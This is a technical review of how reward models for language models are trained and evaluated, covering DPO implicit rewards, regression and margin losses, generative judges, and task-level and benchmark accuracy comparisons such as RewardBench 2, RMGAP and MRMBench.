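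The finding has limits. The imitation models were unusually strong on two of the binary tasks, because the code models had already been trained on a lot of Python and Lambada closely resembles ordinary pretraining. Askell and colleagues mention another team that trained on only thousands of mathematics problems and found that binary discrimination helped, so right-or-wrong pairs may help more when examples are scarce. The sorting of datasets into binary and ranked is also debatable. HellaSwag marks one answer per question as correct, and it counts as ranked only because the other answers are less sensible rather than strictly wrong.

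Binary pairs had an advantage in preliminary training. Askell and colleagues first trained models on pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on a small target dataset. To make binary pairs, they converted each ranked pair, in which A beats B, into two: "good: A" beats "bad: A", and "bad: B" beats "good: B". With 500 pairs from the target dataset, the models that started on binary pairs were 5% more accurate on average than those that started on ranked pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2%. Their explanation is that a model that has learned one ranking, such as what Reddit users like, has to undo it when the next dataset ranks things differently.

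### Implicit reward models

The imitation models in that study scored answers by their log-probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses log-probabilities, but it derives its score from the RLHF objective. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and the trained policy also serves as an implicit reward model.

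The derivation starts from the best policy under the penalised objective, now written as a formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is again the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

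$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one subtracts their rewards:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\rho(B \mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss needs only this difference. DPO puts the right-hand side into the loss and trains the policy to fit the annotators' choices. The implicit reward model's score for an answer is then $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which is $\beta$ times the answer's gain in log-probability during training.

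The film review example from the start shows that this works. With scores of 1.5 for answer A and 0.9 for answer B, a $\beta$ of 0.3 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy writes A 88% of the time. The implicit scores are 0.3 × ln(0.88/0.5), or 0.17, for A and 0.3 × ln(0.12/0.5), or −0.43, for B. Both are 1.33 lower than the original scores, so the margin is still 0.6. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that, in general, the implicit reward differs from the original reward only by a term that depends on the question alone.

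Dividing by the starting model's probability is essential. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) warns that a policy can be optimal under this objective and still prefer the answer that people rejected. For example, if the starting model writes A only 5% of the time, the best policy writes it 28% of the time and still favours B. An evaluator who compared raw probabilities would pick B, but the implicit scores still put A ahead by 0.6, because A gained probability and B lost it.

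In theory, then, an implicit reward model can represent the same preferences as an explicit one, which outputs its score through an added layer. Lin and colleagues tested whether it learns them equally well. They trained both kinds from Gemma and Mistral models on three collections of chatbot preferences. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other collections, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data in this way, the implicit models were 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at most.

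Implicit reward models could beat explicit ones on familiar data and still do worse on other data. After training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, the implicit version of Gemma 7B was more accurate than the explicit one on held-out dialogues (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the other collections (66.3% to 68.3%). One exception was the implicit Gemma 2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, which scored about one point higher than the explicit version on two other collections.

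Results on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, fit the same pattern. An implicit model trained with DPO got 55.4% of pairs right, while several explicit models got 62 to 70%. This evidence is weaker because the models were not trained on the same data.

### Why implicit models generalise differently

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause by training both kinds of model from the same starting network, with the same data and loss, so that they differ only in how they compute the score.

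An explicit model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the score of an answer the model has not seen. For an explicit model, and assuming that the representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

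The angle brackets denote a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The new answer's score rises if its meaning is closer to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, even if it shares no words with the chosen answer.

For an implicit model, the change also depends on the particular tokens. If the chosen answer contains "agree", training makes "agree" more probable at that point in the sentence by taking probability from other words that could stand there, such as "concur". A paraphrase with "concur" may then get a lower score than before, even though it means the same thing.

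To test this, Razin and colleagues used statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, which counted as better, and four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate, because they almost always preferred the paraphrases that expressed disagreement.

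An implicit model can evidently learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not produce a single correct route. This result counts against other researchers' suggestion that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

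They then trained six models on ordinary data. UltraFeedback contains chatbot answers judged by GPT-4, and RewardMATH contains solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
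| RewardMATH | Same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Changes in wording hurt the implicit models, as the theory predicts. But they scored ten points higher than the explicit models when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite for a Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench's reasoning section, which also consists of mathematics and code, the explicit version scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. Token-level cues explain the paraphrase results well, but the effect of a new subject remains unsettled.

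Liao and colleagues did not try DPO, so nobody knows yet how an implicit model would do on their tasks. It might handle the labels well, because "positive" and "negative" appear in the same form in training and in the test, and Razin and colleagues cite a proof that implicit models can generalise to new questions when the possible answers stay the same. But the rationales vary freely, and they contribute far more tokens to the score than the label does.

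### Learning how much better an answer is

All the recipes so far record only which answer is better, so for similarity ratings they lose how much better it is. If the gold score is 2.8, answers of 2.7, 2.0 and 1.1 are off by 0.1, 0.8 and 1.7. The Bradley-Terry loss nevertheless treats the preference for 2.7 over 2.0 the same way as the preference for 2.7 over 1.1.

A developer could instead train a reward model by regression, to predict ratings directly. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from Nvidia, compared regression with Bradley-Terry training. Earlier comparisons had been unfair because each dataset held either ratings or preferences, not both. Here, annotators rated two answers for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better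 or much better. The team removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference, which left 6,766 for training.

They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, $\sigma$ is the function that turns this difference into a probability, and $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference, the versions are

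$$\text{regular} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \text{margin} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

For the film review's score difference of 0.6, the regular loss is 0.44. If the annotator had called A "much better", the margin loss would be 2.49 and the scaled loss 1.31. The margin loss pushes the model to separate the scores by at least 3 units, while the scaled loss counts the pair three times.

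All models started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the regular and margin versions both scored 91.5%, the scaled version 92.7%, and regression on helpfulness ratings 93.0%. The last two are effectively tied, because with 2,985 test pairs each score has a standard error of at least half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. Ratings and preferences also complement each other. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A model trained first by regression and then with the scaled loss reached 93.7%, and further adjusting its weights raised this to 94.1%.

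Regression also has the practical benefit that its scores keep the meaning of the original ratings, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful at all. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale, and the best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, not learn such distances. An ordinary classifier can learn the order, and they report good results with classifiers in a set of more than 12,000 training runs. Order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for training a policy with a KL penalty, where margins of 0.6 and 0.06 led to very different policies in the earlier example.

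Learning distances can also improve the order itself. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, although nobody compared them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this idea without needing exact measures of strength. They put comparisons into small groups, sort each group from strongest to weakest preference, and train the reward model so that its score gaps follow the same order. Each group ends with an artificial comparison whose gap is fixed at zero, so that the real gaps have to be positive. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the gaps in order of strength and $s_{k+1}$ is the zero, the loss is

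$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_{k+1}}}$$

This loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss when the group has one real comparison, but the two can differ when it has two. Suppose a reward model has a gap of 1.7 on a strong preference and 0.5 on a weak one. This loss is then 0.87, and it rises to 1.76 if the gaps are swapped. The Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the two pairs, is 0.64 in both cases, so it cannot correct the model with the swapped gaps.

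The benefit depended on how preference strength was measured. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. When they measured strength by how much the four agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, rose by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry training, and the method matched Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. When they used the annotators' statements that a preference was slight or clear, the gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Annotators' response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to write justifications.

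For a similarity task, the gold score provides a measure of strength. The developer could train by regression on each answer's distance from the gold score, or weight each pair of answers by the difference between their distances. Liao and colleagues did neither, so their label-trained models learned that 1.1 is wrong when the gold score is 2.8, but not that 2.0 is less wrong. The gold scores are noisy, as the carrot example showed, and the MultiPref results suggest that noisy information about strength adds little. A developer might therefore give more weight to sentence pairs on which the original annotators agreed.

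### Training a written verdict

A generative reward model writes an assessment and then a verdict, such as "A" or "B". If training requires a numerical reward, the developer can use the log-probability of the verdict token, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes.

One way to train such a model is to have it imitate people's explanations. Wang and colleagues tried this using their annotators' written reasons for preferring each answer. A model trained to write these justifications and then the verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a model trained to give only the verdict and 91.5% for regular Bradley-Terry training. The dataset was small and the justifications were free-form, so more structured explanations might have helped.

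Newer methods let the model find its own reasons and reward the result. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), the model first learns to write assessments by training on examples. Reinforcement learning then gives it a positive reward if its verdict matches the human label and −1 if it does not. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several assessments of the same pair and compares their rewards. If a correct verdict earns 1 and six out of eight verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.5. The six correct assessments are above average and become more likely, while the two incorrect ones become less likely. If all eight are correct, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the pair.

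*CAMEL* (2026) uses less computation on easy pairs. The model gives a quick verdict and stops if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it reflects briefly and gives a final verdict. The reward depends only on the final verdict. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) adds a third verdict, "equal", so that the model isn't forced to prefer one of two equally good answers.

Training that rewards correct verdicts would suit label-sensitive pairs, since the gold label already determines which verdict is correct. But rewarding the verdict alone also reinforces faulty reasons that happen to lead to it, so *Judging the Justification* (2026) ranks its training examples first by verdict and then by the quality of the reasons.

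Which generative model is most accurate depends on the test. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model that scores each answer against a list of criteria averaged 69.1% across a set of mostly difficult benchmarks, while two larger models trained to reason before judging averaged 65.6% and 65.8%. But on RewardBench's chat section, the larger models reached 95.3% and the criteria-based model 85.4%.

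Written verdicts are also slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that a regression or Bradley-Terry model needs about as much computation per answer as generating one token, while a written assessment can take hundreds of tokens. Reinforcement learning requires this extra computation for every answer the policy writes.

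## Accuracy by task, from sentiment to sentence similarity

Label-trained reward models lead by about 11 points overall, but the lead varies by task. It is between 2 and 10 points on six of the eight tasks, 22 on AppReviews and 38 on STS-B.

Liao and colleagues report accuracy for each task and base model, but they don't average each task's results across the five base models. The means and gaps in this table are new calculations from their figures, with the range across base models in brackets. The last column shows the number of base models whose gap is unlikely to be explained by chance in the choice of test pairs.

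| Task | Ranking-trained | Label-trained | Gap | Clear gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.2% (82.9–93.1) | 93.4% (92.2–94.7) | 3.2 | 1 of 5 |
| MR (sentiment) | 88.4% (80.3–91.1) | 90.8% (88.5–92.1) | 2.4 | 1 of 5 |
| AGNews (topic) | 88.2% (85.6–89.7) | 95.1% (94.1–96.7) | 6.9 | 5 of 5 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 86.0% (83.0–88.6) | 89.6% (87.5–91.1) | 3.6 | 4 of 5 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 77.6% (71.3–84.0) | 85.2% (82.4–87.2) | 7.5 | 2 of 5 |
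| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.2% (70.2–80.5) | 86.6% (83.8–88.2) | 9.3 | 5 of 5 |
| AppReviews (star rating) | 69.4% (65.3–74.9) | 91.5% (90.3–92.8) | 22.2 | 5 of 5 |
| STS-B (similarity score) | 56.6% (46.8–64.9) | 94.2% (92.5–97.1) | 37.6 | 5 of 5 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded means.)

### Two tasks behind most of the gap

AppReviews and STS-B, the two graded tasks, account for 64% of the sum of the eight gaps. On the six categorical tasks, label training raises average accuracy by 5.5 points, from 84.6% to 90.1%. The two sentiment tasks with a choice of "positive" or "negative" gained about 3 points, much less than the 11 an evaluator might expect on a new sentiment task from the overall figures alone.

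The training method also changes which tasks look hard. STS-B is by far the worst task for the ranking-trained models but the second best for the label-trained ones, behind AGNews, so its pairs are evidently not hard for every reward model of this size. The label-trained models' 94.2% accuracy on STS-B only shows that they can detect large errors, though, because every wrong score in the test is off by at least one point. The gap between the best and worst tasks is 34 points for the ranking-trained models and only 10 for the label-trained ones.

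Differences in percentage points can mislead when the starting levels differ. Label training raises accuracy by more points on QQP than on AGNews, but it cuts the ranking-trained models' error rate by 41% on QQP (from 22.8% of pairs to 13.4%) and by 59% on AGNews (from 11.8% to 4.9%). The reduction is 21% on MR and 87% on STS-B.

The ranking-trained models' low scores on QQP and MRPC are only about three points below the GLUE crowdworkers' agreement with the gold labels. On STS-B, the models preferred the wrong answer in 43% of pairs, whereas the crowdworkers would probably have done so in very few, because their ratings closely followed the gold scores.

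### Differences between base models

On STS-B, the ranking-trained models scored 46.8% with ChatGLM3, 50.5% with Bloom, 58.7% with Llama 2, 62.3% with Mistral and 64.9% with Baichuan2. The ChatGLM3 and Bloom results are within the range that guessing would usually produce, so they don't show that either model can distinguish a good similarity score from a bad one. The other three models scored above chance, but far below their own results on every categorical task.

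ChatGLM3 lowers most of the ranking-trained averages. Its ranking-trained reward model is the worst of the five on seven tasks, by about 9 points on MR and 6 on SST-2, but the best on AppReviews, with 74.9%. Without ChatGLM3, the gap on MR almost disappears (90.4% against 90.7%) and the gap on SST-2 falls to 1.5 points. The gaps on AGNews, QQP and the two graded tasks hardly change, at 6.6, 7.5, 23.6 and 35.4 points.

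The ranking-trained model is ahead in three of the 40 comparisons. Two of these leads, Mistral on MR and Baichuan2 on SST-2, seem to be a single test pair each. The third is Bloom on MR, where the ranking-trained model scored 91.1% and the label-trained one 88.5%. This difference of about 16 pairs out of 618 is within sampling error.

### Which gaps could be chance

Liao and colleagues don't state how many pairs they held out, so any check of sampling error relies on counts inferred from the decimals of their reported accuracies, such as 313 pairs for MRPC, 547 for STS-B and 801 for AppReviews. Weighting each task's accuracy by its inferred count reproduces all ten overall averages in the paper to two decimal places, which supports these counts.

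On MRPC, Baichuan2's accuracy is 78.0% for ranking and 83.1% for labels, a gap of 5.1 points. The standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so the gap would have to exceed 6.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. On MNLI, which has 1,341 pairs, a gap of about 2.5 points is enough.

By this standard, 28 of the 40 gaps are clear. If the two training methods were equally good, about two of the 40 comparisons would cross the threshold by chance. Some gaps are close to the threshold. For Baichuan2 on AGNews, the gap is 4.8 points and the threshold is 4.5. The gaps on the graded tasks are several times larger than their thresholds.

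The check treats the two reward models as if they had been tested on separate test sets, so comparing their results pair by pair might make some of the doubtful gaps clear. On MRPC, for example, label training scores higher with all five base models, but only two of the gaps are clear. Neither check accounts for variation between training runs, because the paper reports only one result per model and method.

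### The age of the result

The five base models date from 2022 and 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the eight-task test with newer ones. The closest later work, *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also trains language models on tasks such as STS-B, but it computes the reward directly from the gold label, so it has no learned reward model whose accuracy could be compared. A correct class earns 1 and a wrong one 0, while a similarity score earns 2.5 minus its distance from the gold score.

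It therefore remains open whether a current ranking-trained reward model would still do little better than chance on STS-B. Benchmarks of newer reward models can show, more broadly, whether their accuracy still depends heavily on the task.

### RewardBench 2

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of the domains, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones for each prompt, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

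The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.9 meets both conditions, since the margin is 0.7 and the spread is 0.4. With scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8, it would meet only the first, since the margin would be 0.2 and the spread 2.0.

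Malik and colleagues list results for 25 leading models. The averages in this table are again new calculations from their figures.

| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark sets the right answer | Average of 25 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 450 | A refusal where one is due; GPT-4o judges compliance using rubrics | 89.8% | 72.6–96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the real prompt; the wrong answers respond to altered versions | 86.5% | 72.9–97.6 |
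| Ties | 102 | Any valid answer, checked by hand | 75.8 | 60.6–88.3 |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that the answer is accurate | 72.3% | 56.8–82.9 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 66.0% | 53.4–81.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirms that the answer obeys the instruction | 41.1% | 33.1–55.3 |

All 25 models score lowest on precise instruction following. This domain adds instructions such as "Answer without the letter u" to ordinary questions, so a reward model may have to prefer an answer for a property that has little to do with how helpful or well written it is. Because the domain is small, each model's score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, but the gap between these scores and those in other domains is much larger.

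As with the eight language tasks, the overall score depends on how the domains are weighted. Malik and colleagues weight them equally, as does the official leaderboard on Hugging Face. With equal weights, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model used as a judge, leads with 77.2, just ahead of QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a dedicated reward model, with 76.7. If every prompt counted equally instead, QRM-Gemma would lead by 83.0 to 78.9, because its strongest domains, safety and focus, contain half of the prompts. Gemini's advantage is largest in precise instruction following and math, which contain fewer than a fifth of the prompts.

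### Allowing for guessing

An accuracy of 41% would be worse than useless on a test with two answers, but it is well above chance on a test with four. One rough way to put such scores on a common scale is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to perfection a model has covered. If $a$ is its accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of guessing, this share is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Liao and colleagues' ranking-trained Llama 2 model scored 92.2% on SST-2 and 58.7% on STS-B. Guessing gets 50% on both, so the model covered 84% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on SST-2 and 17% on STS-B. QRM-Gemma, a much larger and newer reward model near the top of the 2025 table, was about as uneven. It scored 95.8% on safety and 37.2% on precise instruction following. Guessing gets 25% on both, so it covered 94% and 16% of the distance.

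The adjustment corrects only for guessing. It can't show whether STS-B pairs are as hard as prompts about the letter u, and it doesn't apply to Ties, whose score is not simply the share of correct choices.

### RMGAP

*RMGAP* uses similar domain names but tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the answer whose style suits the request. Each of its 1,097 items has four differently styled answers to the same question, varying in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a new version of the question that calls for that style. In one item, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and highly formal definition goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a chatty explanation goes with a request from someone planning a workshop for teenagers.

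Language models wrote the answers and the tailored questions, and other language models reviewed them. People inspected a random 20% of the items. The math and code answers all passed a correctness check, so a reward model can't score well in the reasoning domain by spotting mistakes.

This table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Reward model | Type | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
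| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Explicit | 69.7% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | Generative | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% |

The Skywork model's accuracy differs by only about 7 points across domains, compared with dozens of points on RewardBench 2. The order of the domains also depends on the type of model. The two explicit models did worst on reasoning, while Qwen3-235B did worst on writing and did nearly as well on reasoning as on chat.

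*RMGAP* also reports how often each model ranked the right answer first among all four, which helps interpret other best-of-four results. The Skywork model averaged 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on sets of four. If the three comparisons in each set were independent, it would win all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but they share the same right answer, so a high score for that answer helps in all three. Another explicit model, GRM-Llama3.1-8B, got 63.9% of pairs and 40.5% of sets right. The 41.1% average for precise instruction following on RewardBench 2 may therefore correspond to roughly 64% of pairs, although the relation may differ between the two benchmarks.

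A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can score below 50% if ties count as failures. *RMGAP* scores ties this way, counting a pair as correct only if the right answer gets a strictly higher score. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 30.0% of pairs right when it rated each answer separately with a whole number from 1 to 10. Frequent ties are the likely reason, since picking answers at random would have produced a much higher score.

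Rewording a request can also change how a reward model ranks the answers. *RMGAP* has three versions of each request, all with the same meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions only 58.0% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 16.3% of the time, even though the two models had almost the same pairwise accuracy (70.0% and 69.8%).

### MRMBench

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model's hidden representation of an answer contains information about six qualities, rather than asking the model to compare answers. For each quality in their benchmark, MRMBench, they freeze the reward model, train a simple classifier on its representations of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers, and test the classifier on about 1,000 new ones. The gold labels come from ratings in two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF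 for harmlessness and HelpSteer for the other five qualities.

MRMBench has an easy version with two labels per quality, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and a hard version that adds a middle label, such as "partially correct". GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average on both versions among the models in the paper's main comparison.

| Quality | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 87.3% |
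| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 63.0% |

GPM's 90.9% on harmlessness is probably a better result than its 91.1% on complexity. On complexity, five other reward models, built on several base models, all scored 90.9%. The simplest explanation is that their classifiers gave every answer the more common label, and that about 91% of the test answers have this label. If so, GPM's score is hardly better than always choosing that label. Its 82.2% on verbosity matches two other models exactly and may have the same cause. On harmlessness, some models scored as low as 54.5%, so GPM's score seems to be a real achievement. Huo and colleagues merged the original ratings partly to balance the labels, but the repeated scores suggest that the labels are still unbalanced.

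The labels also explain how a harder version can have a higher score, as with helpfulness. Adding a third label changes the boundaries between labels and how common each one is, as well as their number. Evaluators comparing qualities should report the share of the most common label next to each accuracy.

A high score here means that a simple classifier can extract the quality from the reward model's representation, but the reward the model assigns may depend little on that quality. For example, a model might represent correctness well and still score a fluent wrong answer above a correct one.

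### The same reward model on different benchmarks

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) collected scores for 21 reward models on several benchmarks in September 2026. The scores show how much a conclusion about a model depends on the test. The table below shows two of the models. The PPE benchmark has one part based on human preferences and another based on correct answers.

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
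|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| PPE, human preferences | 70.6 | 52.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 75.1 | 54.8 |
| RMB, pairs | 81.2 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 57.5 |

On RewardBench 2, the two models are 1.5 points apart, and QRM-Gemma ties for second place among the 21 models. Its average over all six columns is the lowest. *Diffusion Reward Models* reused published figures where it could, taking most of them from the paper that introduced the new Skywork models, so the Skywork team probably measured its own model's lead.

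Benchmarks can also use the same domain name for nearly opposite judgments. In the safety domain of RewardBench 2, the right answer declines the request and the three wrong ones comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would do very well. The safety questions in *RMGAP* only sound alarming, and the benchmark excludes every item in which an answer refused. RM-Bench includes both kinds of prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 284 harmful prompts that call for a refusal and 157 harmless ones, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, that call for a proper answer. Reporting accuracy separately for these two groups would expose a reward model that favours refusals regardless of the prompt.

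The scoring procedure differs even between papers that use the same data. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each best-of-four item from RewardBench 2 into three pairwise comparisons so that its generative judges can handle it. Malik and colleagues tested generative models in two ways, by having them choose among all four answers and by having them rate each answer separately. They reported whichever method worked better. RM-Bench, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), combines right and wrong answers into nine pairs per prompt, of varying difficulty, and averages over them.

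High scores may also reflect earlier exposure to the test. According to zhilin123's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the first Skywork preference dataset, which had topped the RewardBench ranking, accidentally overlapped with the benchmark. The dataset's makers released a second version after Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, pointed out the overlap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now marks the first benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well, while the lab's *RewardBench 2* page still lists the newer one as unsaturated.

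A little training on similar examples can greatly change a model's score in one domain. In *VERA* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge had fallen to 49.6% on held-out safety items from RewardBench 2 after repeated updates on other data. *VERA* then trained it for 24 steps on 900 pairs from a separate part of the same benchmark. Its safety accuracy rose to 80.6% when the pairs were chosen at random and to 86.9% when they were chosen to target likely errors. Its accuracy on a separate set of human preference judgments fell slightly, from 66.4% to 65.7% and 65.2% respectively. The safety test had only 180 items, but a gain of more than 30 points is far larger than its sampling error.

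## Finding out why accuracy falls on some tasks

Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between their two kinds of reward model to an imbalance in the ranked pairs, most of which contain two answers with the same label. They argue that a reward model trained on such pairs learns to prioritize the quality of the rationale over the correctness of the label. They call this objective mismatch because the tasks mostly measure label accuracy.

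A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an answer's score has two parts, $a$ points for a correct label and $q$ points for the quality of the rationale. If answers A and B have the same label, the label points cancel:

$$r_A - r_B = q_A - q_B$$

A same-label pair teaches the reward model about rationales but not how large $a$ should be. On a test pair in which only A has the gold label, the difference in reward is $a + q_A - q_B$. If $q_A - q_B$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the reward model picks A with probability $\Phi(a/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With $a = 1$ and $s = 0.8$, accuracy is 89%. It drops to 69% if $a$ falls to 0.4, or if $a$ stays at 1 and $s$ rises to 2. Same-label pairs could lower accuracy both by leaving only the few remaining pairs to teach $a$ and by widening the spread of $q$.

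This is a case of a more general problem. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how several reward functions can fit the same limited set of preferences, so the data don't determine which one is true.

### Testing the imbalance explanation

If imbalance alone explained why the gap varies, the tasks with the most same-label pairs would have the largest gaps. The first column of figures in this table comes from Liao and colleagues, and the others are calculated from their results. The third is the fine-tuned model's error rate before reinforcement learning, averaged over the five base models.

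| Task | Pairs with the same label | Training pairs with different labels | Fine-tuned model's errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6% | about 890 | 4% | 3.2 |
| MR | 93.5% | about 1,090 | 9% | 2.4 |
| AGNews | 92.5% | about 1,200 | 7% | 6.9 |
| QQP | 86.4% | about 2,310 | 14% | 9.3 |
| MRPC | 81.1% | about 1,830 | 17% | 7.5 |
| MNLI | 78.6% | about 3,370 | 16% | 3.6 |
| AppReviews | 75.4% | about 3,100 | 31% | 22.2 |

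(The counts assume that the training pairs had the same mix as the reported shares.)

Instead, tasks with a larger share of same-label pairs tend to have a smaller gap, with a correlation of about −0.6. AppReviews has the least imbalance and by far the largest gap. It had more than three times as many pairs with different labels as SST-2, where accuracy was 90% with fewer than 900 such pairs.

But with only seven tasks, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight, and leaving out AppReviews shrinks it to −0.3. It is safer to conclude only that the shares don't show the predicted pattern, not that imbalance helps.

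The shares also depend on how hard each task is. When the fine-tuned model is sure of a label, all five of its sampled answers will probably have it, but when the model is unsure, the labels will vary. Tasks with more errors therefore tend to have more mixed pairs (the correlation is about 0.9). Imbalance could lower accuracy on every task while differences in difficulty hide its effect. Only an experiment that changes the mix within one task could show whether it does.

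Liao and colleagues give no share for STS-B, probably because almost every pair would count as label-sensitive. Sampled similarity scores, such as 2.6 and 2.8, nearly always differ. If this is the reason, STS-B has hardly any imbalance, even though it has the largest gap of any task.

### Rankings made without the gold label

GPT-4 ranked the sampled answers without seeing the gold label, so it could have put the wrong answer first. On SST-2 this was probably rare. On AppReviews, GPT-4 had to guess a user's star rating from a text that may not reveal it. On STS-B, it may have had to choose between 2.6 and 2.8 when the gold score was 2.8, and a well-written rationale for 2.6 could easily have led it to rank that answer first. The study doesn't report how often GPT-4's rankings agreed with the gold labels, so this is conjecture.

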